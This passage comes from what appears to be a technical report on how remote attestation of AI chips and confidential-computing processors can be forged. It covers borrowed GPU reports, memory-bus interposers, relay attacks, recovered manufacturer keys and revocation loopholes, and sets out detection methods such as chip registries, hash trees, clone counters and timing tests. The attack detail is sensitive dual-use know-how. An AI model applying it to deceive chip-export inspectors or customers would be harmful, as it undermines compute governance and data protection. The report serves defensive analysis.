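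This supports the concern that a GPU's stronger key does not make up for Intel's P-256 keys. An operator who has the processor's key needs only one genuine GPU to answer attestation requests, and that GPU could answer for many customers if they never compare device numbers.

An inspector who counts GPUs would be harder to fool with borrowed reports. Each report carries a real chip's device number, so borrowing can't create new numbers, and using a report twice produces a duplicate. A timing check might also detect the delay from forwarding the nonce, as in the Malaysian example.

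NVIDIA could make borrowing harder by having the GPU sign data that identifies the virtual machine and its session. This would work against an operator who has only the processor's key, but an operator who also has the GPU's key could sign that data too.

### False reports signed with keys that never left the chip

Two attacks from September 2026 produced false attestation reports without taking any key. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that sits between the processor and its memory and drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to fit the board and can do the rest in software. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

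On Intel's TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine running software of their choice. They overwrote the processor's record of that software with the measurement of a trusted program, then requested a report. Intel's genuine firmware signed the false measurement. The attack worked in both TDX's default mode and its stronger mode, which adds a cryptographic check on memory.

In the default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and put everything back without changing the customer's attestation status. A customer could therefore receive a report that was true when the chip signed it and lose the protection an hour later. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack of its type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system;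 earlier ones had only read its data. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, but the researchers forged attestation only on Intel's.

The other attack required no physical tampering. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how software on an AMD server can redirect the security processor's memory accesses, which leaves important protections switched off. The server's operator can then read and change a customer's virtual machine or produce valid attestation reports with false contents.

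These attacks leave a verifier with different problems from those that a stolen or recovered key creates.

| | Extracted or recovered processor key | Borrowed GPU report | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone outside the chip have its private key? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a genuine chip behind the report? | Not necessarily | Yes, in another computer | Yes, in the machine that answers |
| What is false? | Anything the forger chooses | The supposed link between the GPU and the customer's machine | The record of what the virtual machine started with |
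| Does the forger have to keep a genuine chip running? | No | Yes | Yes, with the board fitted |

DDRop would help an operator steal data or hide which software is running. It could not make a data centre look larger than it is, because each false report still uses up a real processor.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A customer who has checked a report still has to send data to the machine that produced it. Many services use attested TLS for this, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. The customer can then tell that the encrypted connection ends inside the approved software.

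In 2026 a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a flaw in the remote attestation used in confidential computing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The flaw, which was rated high severity, affects Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems.

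*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tying trusted hardware to the organisation that runs it, distinguishes two attacks that are easily confused. One is a relay attack, in which the attacker gets a report from the genuine machine over one connection and shows it to the customer over another. The customer checks the report, which is genuine, and then encrypts the data to the attacker. This attack requires no key from any chip and is close to what Chuang and colleagues did with the GPU. The customer might never notice it. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe a version in which the attacker reads each request and forwards it to the real service, so the answers are all correct.

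In a diversion attack, a connection intended for one machine goes to another that also passes attestation. The customer accepts the connection because the protocol checks what software a machine runs but not whose machine it is. Diversion does little harm if the other machine is secure, so *TEE Anchor* treats it as a threat only when the connection ends at a machine that somebody can physically attack.

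That reasoning depends on keys leaving chips only through physical attacks. An attacker who could compute keys from certificates would not need a badly guarded data centre. The attacker could give any ordinary computer the identity of a processor in a well-guarded data centre, and would then only have to redirect the customer's connection to that computer. The customer's protocol would still accept it as an approved machine.

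Sources differ on whether better protocols can prevent relay attacks. According to SC Media, the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped the attacks. *TEE Anchor* counts relay attacks as preventable if the signed report contains data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate, and attributes them to designs that include only a nonce. The difference may be partly one of terminology, since SC Media uses "diversion" and "relay" almost interchangeably. It hardly matters for a forger with the device key, who can sign a report containing whatever connection data the customer expects.

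### Android's leaked keys

The researchers ran all of these experiments in laboratories or on their own machines. With Android phones, forgers have used other people's attestation keys outside the laboratory for years, and very many devices often share one key.

An Android phone can attest that an app's keys are in secure hardware and that nobody has modified the phone's operating system. Banks and other services use this to refuse tampered phones. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that manufacturers had to install a Google-supplied batch attestation key at the factory in each device with Android 8.0 or later. Phones in the same batch share a key, so a service cannot use it to recognise an individual owner.

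The file that holds such a key and its certificates is called a keybox. Attackers have obtained keyboxes by exploiting flaws in phones' secure hardware, among other ways. Guardsquare (2026), a mobile security company, describes how people share them in forums, social media groups and add-ons for Magisk, a popular tool for modifying Android. They keep changing where they share them and which file formats they use to delay revocation. Someone with a modified phone can load a leaked keybox and have the phone attest as if it were unmodified.

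Google publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, with "KEY_COMPROMISE" among the stated reasons. But A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* points out that revoking a shared key also shuts out every legitimate phone that uses it, potentially a whole manufacturing batch. Revocation also depends on somebody finding the leak. Guardsquare describes it as following the discovery of a key on the public internet, so a forger who kept a keybox private could probably use it for much longer than one who shared it. A government that had computed a GPU's key would have good reason to keep it private.

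Each NVIDIA GPU has its own key, whereas thousands of Android phones normally share a certificate. Revoking an NVIDIA key therefore shuts out only one GPU, and two machines with the same device number are a warning sign. AMD's VLEK, which one cloud provider's machines share, is the closest equivalent to Android's shared certificates among AI servers. If a VLEK leaked, AMD would have to either revoke it for all of those machines or let forgers keep using it.

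Google eventually replaced permanent factory keys. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* describes the new system, in which phones receive their attestation certificates over the internet after leaving the factory.

### Whether the vendors' replies cover computed keys

Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail on the day the team disclosed it. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier "out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

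The two companies design these processors for data centres and expect the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears other tenants and hackers. It is much less reasonable for customers who want protection from the operator, which vendors often advertise as a benefit of confidential computing and which the blockchain networks use it for. An export-control official checking whether a cloud firm still has its chips has the same problem as those networks, because the firm being checked owns the building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that a remote user cannot learn from a standard attestation where a machine is, and so cannot tell whether the vendors' assumption holds.

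The exclusion does not cover key recovery, which involves no contact with the machine. Intel excludes physical attacks of the kind the researchers demonstrated, and AMD excludes "physical vector attacks". The accompanying advice to choose an operator with good locks and trustworthy staff would not help against key recovery.

Intel or AMD could also exclude key recovery on the grounds that almost every security design assumes the standard cryptography works. A vendor could fairly argue that a broken signature scheme would affect everyone, but neither company made this argument in its reply to TEE.fail. The argument would also put the duty to act on the vendor, because a customer who can move to a better-guarded data centre still cannot give a chip a new key type.

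*PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large AI models, excludes physical attacks but lists forging TDX reports "by learning the signing key" among the things an adversary may try. That includes computing the key from a certificate.

AMD has also declined to act on a software-only attack. When Shen and Qin reported their extraction to the company in April 2026, AMD answered that no action was necessary because the attack began with a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack did begin with that flaw, but the extracted secret also covers firmware released after AMD dealt with the flaw, so a customer who insisted on the latest version would still have accepted the forgeries.

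The users of these systems have done more than the vendors. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking that hardware is in a secure cloud, or by accepting only individually listed processors kept in guarded places. Such a list protects well against extraction, because an attacker can't get near the listed processors to take their keys. It would fail against key recovery, which requires only a listed processor's certificate.

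## What a recovered manufacturer key adds

A forger with a recovered device key can impersonate one real chip that a manufacturer certified. Manufacturers certify chips with their own keys, and a forger who recovered one of those would not need to start from a real chip. An intermediate key signs certificates for individual chips or for lower intermediates. The root key signs certificates for the highest intermediates.

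Computing a manufacturer's private key takes the same kind of calculation as computing a chip's, and the public key is in a certificate that anyone can download. All the keys in Intel's hierarchy are P-256 and all of NVIDIA's are probably P-384, so these companies' own keys are no harder to compute than their chips' keys. They are much harder to steal, though. Anyone can buy a chip and try to open it, but NVIDIA keeps the intermediate key for its switch trays' TPMs at its headquarters. Researchers have already used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to extract device keys from processors, so key recovery would make a bigger difference for manufacturer keys, which nobody can extract that way.

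### Certificates for chips that nobody made

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs a certificate for each GPU's identity key when the chip is made. A verifier then treats whoever has the matching private key as that GPU. A forger with the provisioning authority's key could sign the same kind of certificate for a key pair generated on an ordinary computer. The forger would already know the new private key and could use it to certify an attestation key and sign reports. A verifier checking the signatures up to the genuine root would find them all valid.

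A forger with a recovered manufacturer key can invent as many device numbers as they like. NVIDIA's verifier doesn't check whether a number belongs to a real product. It returns most results as true or false, but it passes on the device number and GPU model as plain text. An inspector who received 10,000 different numbers would have no reason to doubt them without a record of what NVIDIA had made or sold.

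If the inspector has a record of genuine chip numbers, the forger can issue new keys under those numbers. Suppose a register places a GPU in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The forger signs a second certificate for that GPU's number, with a new public key. An ordinary server can then answer as the GPU while the real one is used elsewhere. A verifier that looks up only the number could not detect the change, though one that had stored the GPU's original public key could.

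In the Malaysian example, the company had to recover 1,000 keys to hide the sale of 1,000 GPUs, which would take a quantum computer seven to nine weeks. Recovering one intermediate key instead would take 70 to 90 minutes and let it hide the whole sale.

The forger also chooses the firmware that each false chip appears to run, as someone with a real chip's permanent identity key can. On AMD's processors, an adversary with the intermediate key would not have to recover new device keys after every required update, because they could sign a certificate for the new patch level on the day AMD announced it. This works only if the verifier accepts a certificate from the machine's operator, which AMD's design allows for convenience. A verifier that fetched the certificate from AMD's server would get the genuine one, and the forged report's signature would not match it.

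The GPU model may be harder to fake. In the H100's certificate chain, the provisioning authority sits below an authority for the GPU model. If a verifier checks which model authority is in the chain, a forger with an H100 provisioning key can fake only H100s. If the verifier instead reads the model from the report or the device's certificate, the forger can write in any model. NVIDIA's list of results does not show which method its verifier uses.

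An intermediate key doesn't reveal any existing chip's private key or the secrets stored in a chip. It also can't make a real GPU load altered firmware, because NVIDIA signs firmware with a different key.

### Why the revocation check may still come back "good"

A verifier checks a certificate's status by sending NVIDIA's status service an identifier, not the certificate itself. Under the internet standard, the identifier consists of the issuer and the certificate's serial number, which is separate from the device number. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

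If a forger made up the serial number, a service that checked its records of issued certificates could return "unknown", and an attentive verifier would reject the chip. But the standard allows a service to return "good" for any serial number that the issuer has not revoked. A forger could also avoid an "unknown" response by reusing the serial number of a genuine certificate from the same authority, since the service would then report the status of the genuine one. A "good" response therefore shows only that NVIDIA has not revoked a certificate with that serial number, not that NVIDIA issued the certificate being verified.

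### What the root key adds

Someone with a root key can create new intermediates, so their forgeries are not limited to one product line. The forger could invent an authority for a GPU model that is not yet on sale, or for a factory that does not exist. Revoking intermediates would not help for long, because the forger could quickly replace each one.

It is hard to tell how many NVIDIA products one root covers. NVIDIA says that every identity key in a GB200 switch system chains up to one of its certificate authorities. For the TPMs in those trays, it calls the "common" root the NVIDIA Identity Root CA. It calls the root for the newer Vera Rubin tray the NVIDIA Platform Identity CA. The names suggest two separate roots, in which case recovering one root's key would leave the other product's chain intact.

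A root key may also let its holder forge the data that a verifier checks a report against, depending on what else the manufacturer has put under the same root.

Intel's root key is the most powerful of the three companies' root keys, because Intel's reference data and its list of revoked intermediates also depend on it. Someone who recovered this P-256 key could forge identities for machines that don't exist, make an outdated patch level look current, and publish an empty revocation list. They could also revoke a genuine intermediate, which would shut out honest customers. The forger would still have to get the false data to the verifier. Intel's software lets a data centre keep copies of the data on its own server, so a dishonest operator could supply false copies to any verifier that relied on that server.

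AMD's root signs revocation lists as well as certifying the intermediate, so its holder could also forge both.

NVIDIA signs its reference values under a separate root, so a recovered identity root would not let anyone forge them. This does little to stop invented chips, which can report the published values. The separation matters more for a genuine chip running unapproved firmware, because an operator would have to recover a reference-value key to make that chip's accurate measurements pass.

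A recovered NVIDIA key could also allow false revocation answers, because a certificate authority can certify the responder that reports on its certificates. The holder of an intermediate key could set up a false responder for the chips below that intermediate, and the holder of the root key could do the same for the intermediates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a verifier that runs inside a protected virtual machine in the same server as the GPU. The operator carries that verifier's network traffic and could redirect its revocation queries to the false responder. A regulator's verifier that is in another building and queries NVIDIA directly would be much harder to deceive.

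### How many products one intermediate covers

The manufacturers divide their products among intermediates in different ways.

| Intermediate | Genuine devices it certifies |
|---|---|
| Intel, single-package | Machines with one processor package |
| Intel, multi-package | Machines with several processor packages |
| AMD SEV Key | One product line |
| NVIDIA model authority for the H100 | One GPU model, through the provisioning authority below it |
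| NVIDIA switch tray identity, Vera Rubin | All trays of that model, through numbered authorities below it |
| Each numbered authority for that tray | Some of the trays; NVIDIA does not state which |
| NVIDIA provisioning authority for switch tray TPMs | Some of the output of one manufacturing facility |

Intel's intermediate certificate authorities (CAs) last about 15 years and are not tied to a processor generation, so each covers many years of products. NVIDIA does not state which production years its intermediate identity CAs cover, and the only comparable date it gives is for reference values. The IETF's decoded certificate for the ConnectX-7 is valid for 15 years and was issued by an intermediate CA for that one product.

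NVIDIA publishes four authorities for the Vera Rubin tray, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The gaps in the numbering suggest it has created or reserved others. NVIDIA also has several provisioning authorities at each facility that makes the TPMs.

Dividing the work among many authorities does not limit forgery much. A verifier normally accepts a tray certified by any of the four authorities, so a forger with one of their keys could invent as many trays as a forger with all of them. After a forgery is discovered, the division lets NVIDIA revoke one authority without shutting out every genuine tray of that model. But each additional authority also gives an adversary another public key to attack.

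The table compares the three kinds of key, assuming that the verifier has no list of genuine chips' public keys.

| | Device key | Intermediate key | Root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chips affected | One | All those below the intermediate, often a whole product line | All product lines under the root |
| Forgeries possible | False firmware, an emulated chip or a clone, all under one device number | Any number of chips, under invented or genuine numbers, with any firmware | The same for any product; at Intel also false reference data and revocation lists |
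| What the verifier could notice | Nothing in a single report; possibly one number in two places | Possibly a number that nobody sold, or two public keys for one number | The same, and possibly an intermediate that the manufacturer never published |
| Effect of revocation | Ends the forgery and shuts out one genuine chip | Ends the forgeries and shuts out every genuine chip below the intermediate | No higher key can revoke it; each verifier has to delete its copy, which shuts out every chip under the root |

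### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose an adversary wants to convince a verifier that 100,000 GPUs exist, roughly the number that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers today. Assume a single quantum computer can recover any key in ten minutes, which is faster than current estimates for P-384 but keeps the numbers simple.

Recovering all 100,000 device keys at ten minutes each would take one million minutes, or about 694 days. Recovering one intermediate key would take ten minutes. The adversary would then have to sign 100,000 certificates, which an ordinary computer could do in a few minutes.

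Using 100 quantum computers would shorten the 694 days to a week, but the total computing work would still be 100,000 times that of recovering the one intermediate key. The adversary would also need 100,000 genuine chips whose identities they could borrow, and a copy of each chip's certificate.

The same comparison works for money. Let C be the cost of recovering one device key and N the number of chips to fake. If a manufacturer key costs k times as much as a device key, the device keys cost N × C in total and the manufacturer key costs k × C. The manufacturer key is cheaper when

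N × C > k × C, or N > k.

For Intel, and probably for NVIDIA, k is 1 because the company keys and device keys are of the same type. Recovering the manufacturer key is then cheaper for an adversary who wants to fake two or more chips. At Cook's rough figure of $100 million per P-256 key, recovering the device keys of 100,000 Intel machines would cost $10 trillion, while recovering Intel's root key would cost $100 million.

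AMD's company keys are RSA-4096, which would be harder for a quantum computer to break than the P-384 keys in its chips. If an RSA-4096 key took two weeks and a P-384 key 80 minutes, k would be about 250 in machine time. The RSA computation also needs a larger machine, so the real ratio might be several times higher. An adversary who wanted to fake 50 AMD processors would do better to recover their device keys, but for 100,000 processors, recovering the intermediate key would take far less work. AMD's choice of RSA therefore gives some protection against small forgeries by quantum computer but very little against large ones.

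These sums assume that every key takes the full amount of computation to recover. If an attack run on ordinary computers allowed the same reuse as Pollard's rho, N device keys would take about √N × C. The manufacturer key would then take less computation only when √N > k, or N > k². For 100,000 chips, √N is about 316, so if the first device key took ten minutes, all of them would take a little over two days. A manufacturer key on the same curve would still take only about 1/316 as long. If the attack used a table that let the adversary recover every key after the first with almost no further computation, the difference in computation would hardly matter, and the adversary would choose whichever key was less likely to lead to discovery.

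### When an adversary would still choose device keys

A thief who wants one customer's model weights needs only one false machine. When k is 1, recovering the device key takes the same effort as recovering the intermediate key, but using the device key leaves less evidence. With the device key, the thief sends the chip's own certificate, which contains the public key that NVIDIA or Intel certified. A certificate signed with the intermediate key is one the manufacturer has never seen, so a single copy could reveal that someone else has the key.

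The adversary also has to use device keys if the verifier keeps a list of genuine chips' public keys, because a forged certificate would contain a key that is not on the list, even if its signature were valid. Such a list is therefore much more useful against manufacturer-key forgery than against device-key recovery. With a list in place, the adversary in the fleet example would again have to recover 100,000 device keys.

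An attack that needs many signatures from the same key would leave only device keys as practical targets. An attacker with physical access may also be able to extract a key without computing it. In *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), a security developer estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. An operator with a handful of machines could pay that much for each one.

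If a manufacturer found out that someone had an intermediate key and revoked it, all 100,000 false chips would fail at once, whereas an adversary with separate device keys would lose false chips one at a time. But revoking the intermediate key would also shut out honest customers, so the manufacturer might hesitate, and an adversary could reasonably count on some delay.

### Chrome's decision on P-256

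Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificate chains much like those of AI chips, with a certificate authority (CA) in place of the chip manufacturer and the website's own key in place of the device key. Google has just had to decide how much to trust the different levels of these chains. On 3 December 2026, in the same week as the NSA's warning, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys that use P-256. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning.

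The plan does not apply to the websites' own P-256 keys, which Google only "strongly encourage[s]" site operators to replace. Garrett's explanation is that someone who recovers an intermediate CA's key can sign certificates for any website, while someone who recovers a site's key can impersonate only the sites on its certificate. He thinks each site can reasonably decide for itself how much of that smaller risk to accept.

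Garrett also uses the plan to guess how weak P-256 has become. Chrome will keep trusting CAs with RSA-2048 keys, so its developers probably have reason to think that P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048. But Chrome will still accept P-256 for individual sites, and it does not accept RSA-1024, so P-256 may be stronger than RSA-1024. Garrett admits that this leaves a huge range for how hard P-256 is to break, and he stresses that he is not a cryptographer. The argument also assumes that Chrome's team knows the details of the attack and set its rules by strength alone. Sites have far more P-256 keys than CAs do, so Google may have decided to keep accepting sites' keys partly because replacing them all by March would be impractical.

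The timing is good evidence that Google is worried. In March it set 2029 as the target for its whole move to post-quantum cryptography (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*), but it is now giving P-256 authorities just over three months.

Chrome's plan does not affect AI chips, because their verifiers use other roots. If a verifier applied the same rule to Intel's chain, it would reject every machine in the SGX hierarchy, since the root and both intermediates use P-256 keys. Google can be strict because websites can get certificates from CAs with other key types, often within minutes, whereas Intel's customers have no other authority.

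Leaving the keys at the bottom of the certificate chain unchanged is also riskier for AI chips than for websites. A website's operator can replace its key at any time, but a GPU's identity key stays in its fuses for as long as the chip is in use. Although a recovered processor key exposes only one machine, a customer may send that machine the weights of a leading model.

### eMudhra's three-digit keys

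A CA compromise in October 2026 was unusually close to how an attacker would recover a key. eMudhra, an Indian CA, had eight intermediates with P-384 keys, and anyone could compute the private keys from the public certificates. The computation took less than a second, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026).

The fault was in the private keys, not the curve. A P-384 private key should be a random number about 116 digits long, but Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026) lists eight private keys of one to three digits, including the number 4. Since the public key is the private key times the published point G, an attacker could find the private key by adding G to itself a few hundred times at most and comparing each result with the public key in the certificate. eMudhra traced the mistake to the script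 for its key-generation ceremony in April 2025. During a test, the script created a second, weak set of keys with labels similar to the intended ones, and staff then requested certificates for the weak set.

The first sign of trouble came within weeks, in May 2025, when the signatures on six intermediates' revocation lists failed to verify. eMudhra had signed the lists with the intended keys, but the certificates contained the weak ones. Another CA, Sectigo, reported the failure. eMudhra re-signed the lists with the weak keys, closed the matter as a process error, and left those keys in use for another 16 months.

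A researcher named Wayne eventually proved the problem by signing a short message with all eight keys. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that an attacker with any one of them could have impersonated any website. Nobody knows whether an attacker did. Chrome and Safari accept only certificates that appear in public logs, and Chrome's team found none from the six intermediates that served websites. But according to Generator Labs, common tools such as curl and Python do not check the logs, so a forged certificate shown only to those tools would have left no trace. AI chip attestation does not require certificates to be publicly logged either, so a forgery there would also leave no trace.

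Chrome received the report at 18:05 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the six keys by 19:45. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that it blocked the public keys themselves so that any other certificate containing them would fail too. This was necessary because Sectigo had also issued certificates for the weak keys under its own root. Firefox completed its block at 22:59 UTC, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple's devices followed on 19 October and Microsoft's on 20 October. Other software still accepted the revoked intermediates because it never checked for revocation.

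Mozilla therefore also removed the root from its list of trusted authorities, to protect users of that software. Removing the root affected honest websites. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need to move elsewhere (EconoTimes, *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA*, 2026). Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), includes complaints that two Indian government sites would not load.

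The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would also reject new website certificates under eMudhra's other root after 16 November, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its remaining keys were safe. eMudhra decided to leave the global market for website certificates. Browsers could drop eMudhra because its customers had other CAs to choose from.

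### DigiNotar's 300,000 victims

The eMudhra case shows how far a forger could have reached, but DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that an intruder broke into in 2011, is a better example of measured harm. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the intruder controlled all the servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities, including one that issued government certificates. The intruder did not compute or take away a private key. Investigators found 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

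One of these certificates covered Google's websites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that somebody used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had believed since the end of July that it had contained the intrusion, and learned otherwise only after the certificate appeared in public on 28 August.

The estimate of 300,000 comes from DigiNotar's record of revocation checks. Browsers that received the false certificate queried DigiNotar's status service to find out whether it had been revoked. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that these requests came from 300,000 different internet addresses between 4 August and 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, and that more than 99 per cent of the addresses traced back to Iran. The checks did not protect those users before 29 August because DigiNotar had not yet revoked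 the certificate.

DigiNotar could not determine which certificates the intruder had issued because parts of its server logs were missing. A chip manufacturer would have even less evidence after a key recovery, because the forger would sign on another computer and the manufacturer's logs would be intact but contain no record of the forged certificates. Its status service might still receive queries about certificates it never issued, and these could expose the forger if someone was looking for them.

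## Checks that can still expose a forged chip

A forger with a manufacturer's key can sign a certificate for a chip that never existed. But if the manufacturer records every chip at the factory, a verifier can look the chip up in those records instead of relying on the certificate's signature.

### A list of chips and their public keys

The simplest list would contain only device numbers. It stops a forger from inventing chips, but a forger with an intermediate or root key can still sign a new key for a number on the list.

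To prevent this, the manufacturer can store a hash of each chip's public key next to its number. The verifier hashes the public key in the certificate it receives and compares the result with the stored hash. A newly made key will not match, so a forger with the root key again has to recover device keys one by one. For the fleet of 100,000 GPUs, this would take 694 days of computing instead of ten minutes.

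The manufacturer's list should contain a hash of each chip's permanent identity key, since the H100's attestation key can change with its firmware. AMD would have more work, because it would have to add a new VCEK hash for every chip whenever it released new firmware. Storing hashes instead of keys also lets a manufacturer publish the list without giving attackers millions of public keys to work on.

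Google already uses a list of this kind for Android. According to the Android Developers Blog (2022), phone makers extract a public key from each device in the factory and upload it to Google. When a phone later requests attestation certificates, Google's servers check that it can sign with the matching private key. According to Android's documentation, a phone maker can also certify the keys itself, but it must then pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its certificate authority and its incident response plans.

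A list of chips is only useful if it is complete, and a complete list is unusually easy to make for AI chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips as advanced as those used for AI training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a secret factory making untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art would be very hard to build.

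Chips already in use are harder to list. NVIDIA would have to take their public keys from its factory records, if it kept them. Collecting the keys from the chips' reports instead would be risky, because a forger who already had an intermediate key could get false chips onto the list.

Customers would also need more than the usual verification result, because NVIDIA's current list of claims includes the device number and the GPU model but not the public key or its hash. A customer can look up the device number from the result alone, but has to open the certificates to compare the key.

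The list should also record which chips have failed, because an operator could recover their keys and keep reporting the chips as working. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would lose about 45 a year. If an operator of that size reported no failures for several years, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

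### Protecting the list when signatures may be false

A manufacturer would normally sign such a list and publish it online. If the signing key is P-256 or P-384, anyone able to recover it could add false chips and sign the altered list. A post-quantum signature, designed to withstand quantum computers, would help, but verifiers can also protect the list without any signature.

Every verifier could keep its own copy of the manufacturer's list of chips. An entry with a device number and a 48-byte hash takes up less than 100 bytes, so a list of ten million chips would be smaller than one gigabyte. The manufacturer could deliver the list by hand to regulators in several countries, who would compare their copies from time to time. A forger would then have to alter all the copies.

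Verifiers who don't want to store the whole list can use a hash tree. The manufacturer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes this top hash. For ten million chips the tree has 24 levels, so a verifier who knows the top hash can check one entry with 24 other hashes, a little over a kilobyte of data. The manufacturer can print the top hash in newspapers or read it out over the phone. The attacks on elliptic curves and RSA do not apply to hash functions. A quantum computer would speed up a brute-force search for a matching input, but the search would remain far from feasible for a 384-bit hash.

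The list has to grow because new chips leave the factory every day. A forger might find it easier to get false entries into the next batch than to alter old ones, perhaps by bribing someone at the factory. Verifiers should accept additions but reject unannounced changes to existing entries, and should compare the size of each batch with other records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a database that starts at manufacture and records every transfer, with customs agencies checking shipments against it. A batch of 10,000 entries with no matching shipment would stand out.

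The closest equivalent for server processors is still unfinished. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the Proof of Cloud project has planned a public append-only log, but outsiders cannot yet query it. People also have to confirm each processor's location in person, which would be slow for a large fleet.

### One identity answering in two places

A forger who has recovered device keys will pass the list check, because those keys are on the list. But each recovered key also belongs to a real chip. If that chip is still attesting somewhere else, a verifier that compares reports from both sites will see the same device number in both.

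Login security keys, the small devices that people plug in to sign in to websites, use a counter to detect clones. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) explains that the device raises its counter at each login and the website stores the last value. Suppose the last value was 100 and a clone logs in 40 times, raising the stored value to 140. When the original next logs in, it sends 101, which is lower than the stored value and so reveals that a copy exists. An AI chip could include a similar counter in its reports, which would reveal a clone even if the verifier didn't know where either machine was.

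Both methods fail if only one of the two machines reports. *Personal Marks and Community Certificates* (2011), a proposal for finding cloned smartphones, assumes that the adversary can switch the clone off whenever it might be noticed. With AI chips, the adversary would more likely keep the original from reporting, like the buyer in Shenzhen who never requests a report from the real GPUs.

Duplicate detection works much better against a forger who borrows identities from strangers. If a share c of genuine chips reports to the same database and the forger borrows N identities at random, the chance of avoiding every duplicate is

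(1 − c)^N.

If only 5 per cent of chips report and a forger borrows 100 identities at random, the chance that none belongs to a reporting chip is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. However, a careful forger would prefer identities from scrapped chips or chips whose owners never use attestation.

Someone also has to see the reports from both places, and separate customers and regulators usually don't share theirs. NVIDIA is in the best position to compare them because its service verifies so many GPUs. NVIDIA also answers revocation queries from verifiers run by others, but those queries show the verifier's location rather than the chip's.

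### Tasks that an ordinary server cannot finish in time

An emulated chip can copy a GPU's identity but not its speed. A verifier can therefore send a calculation that a GPU finishes in a fraction of a second and time the reply. The calculation should include a new random number so that nobody can compute the answer in advance.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested several such tasks. In one, an H100 multiplies two square matrices with 32,768 rows each, which takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 70 trillion, operations. A GPU doing 500 trillion operations a second needs about 0.14 seconds, while a server doing 10 trillion a second needs about seven seconds. Some recent server processors have matrix units that narrow this gap, but a server posing as eight GPUs would have to do eight of these tasks at once.

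A verifier can check a GPU's claim that A × B = C without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes roughly 11,000 times fewer operations than multiplying the matrices. A wrong answer passes each round with a probability of at most one half. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which reduces the chance to at most 1 in 32.

In another check, the verifier stores 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's fast memory and, at an unpredictable moment, requests a hash that depends on it. In tests, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead. The check uses little power, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory while it runs, so an operator running a large model would object.

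Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) describe the most precise test in *SAGE*. Their checksum program keeps an A100, the generation before the H100, at 99 per cent of its peak speed. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, and adding a single useless instruction to the program's loop exceeded it.

None of these tasks identifies the chip that did the work. An operator could pass the task to another fast chip, and Monfared and colleagues explicitly accept this if the other GPU is of the same model. In the Malaysian example, the servers near Kuala Lumpur could send the calculations to the GPUs in Shenzhen. The round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds, nearly 28 times the standard deviation Ivanov and colleagues measured, so a verifier near the data centre could notice the delay.

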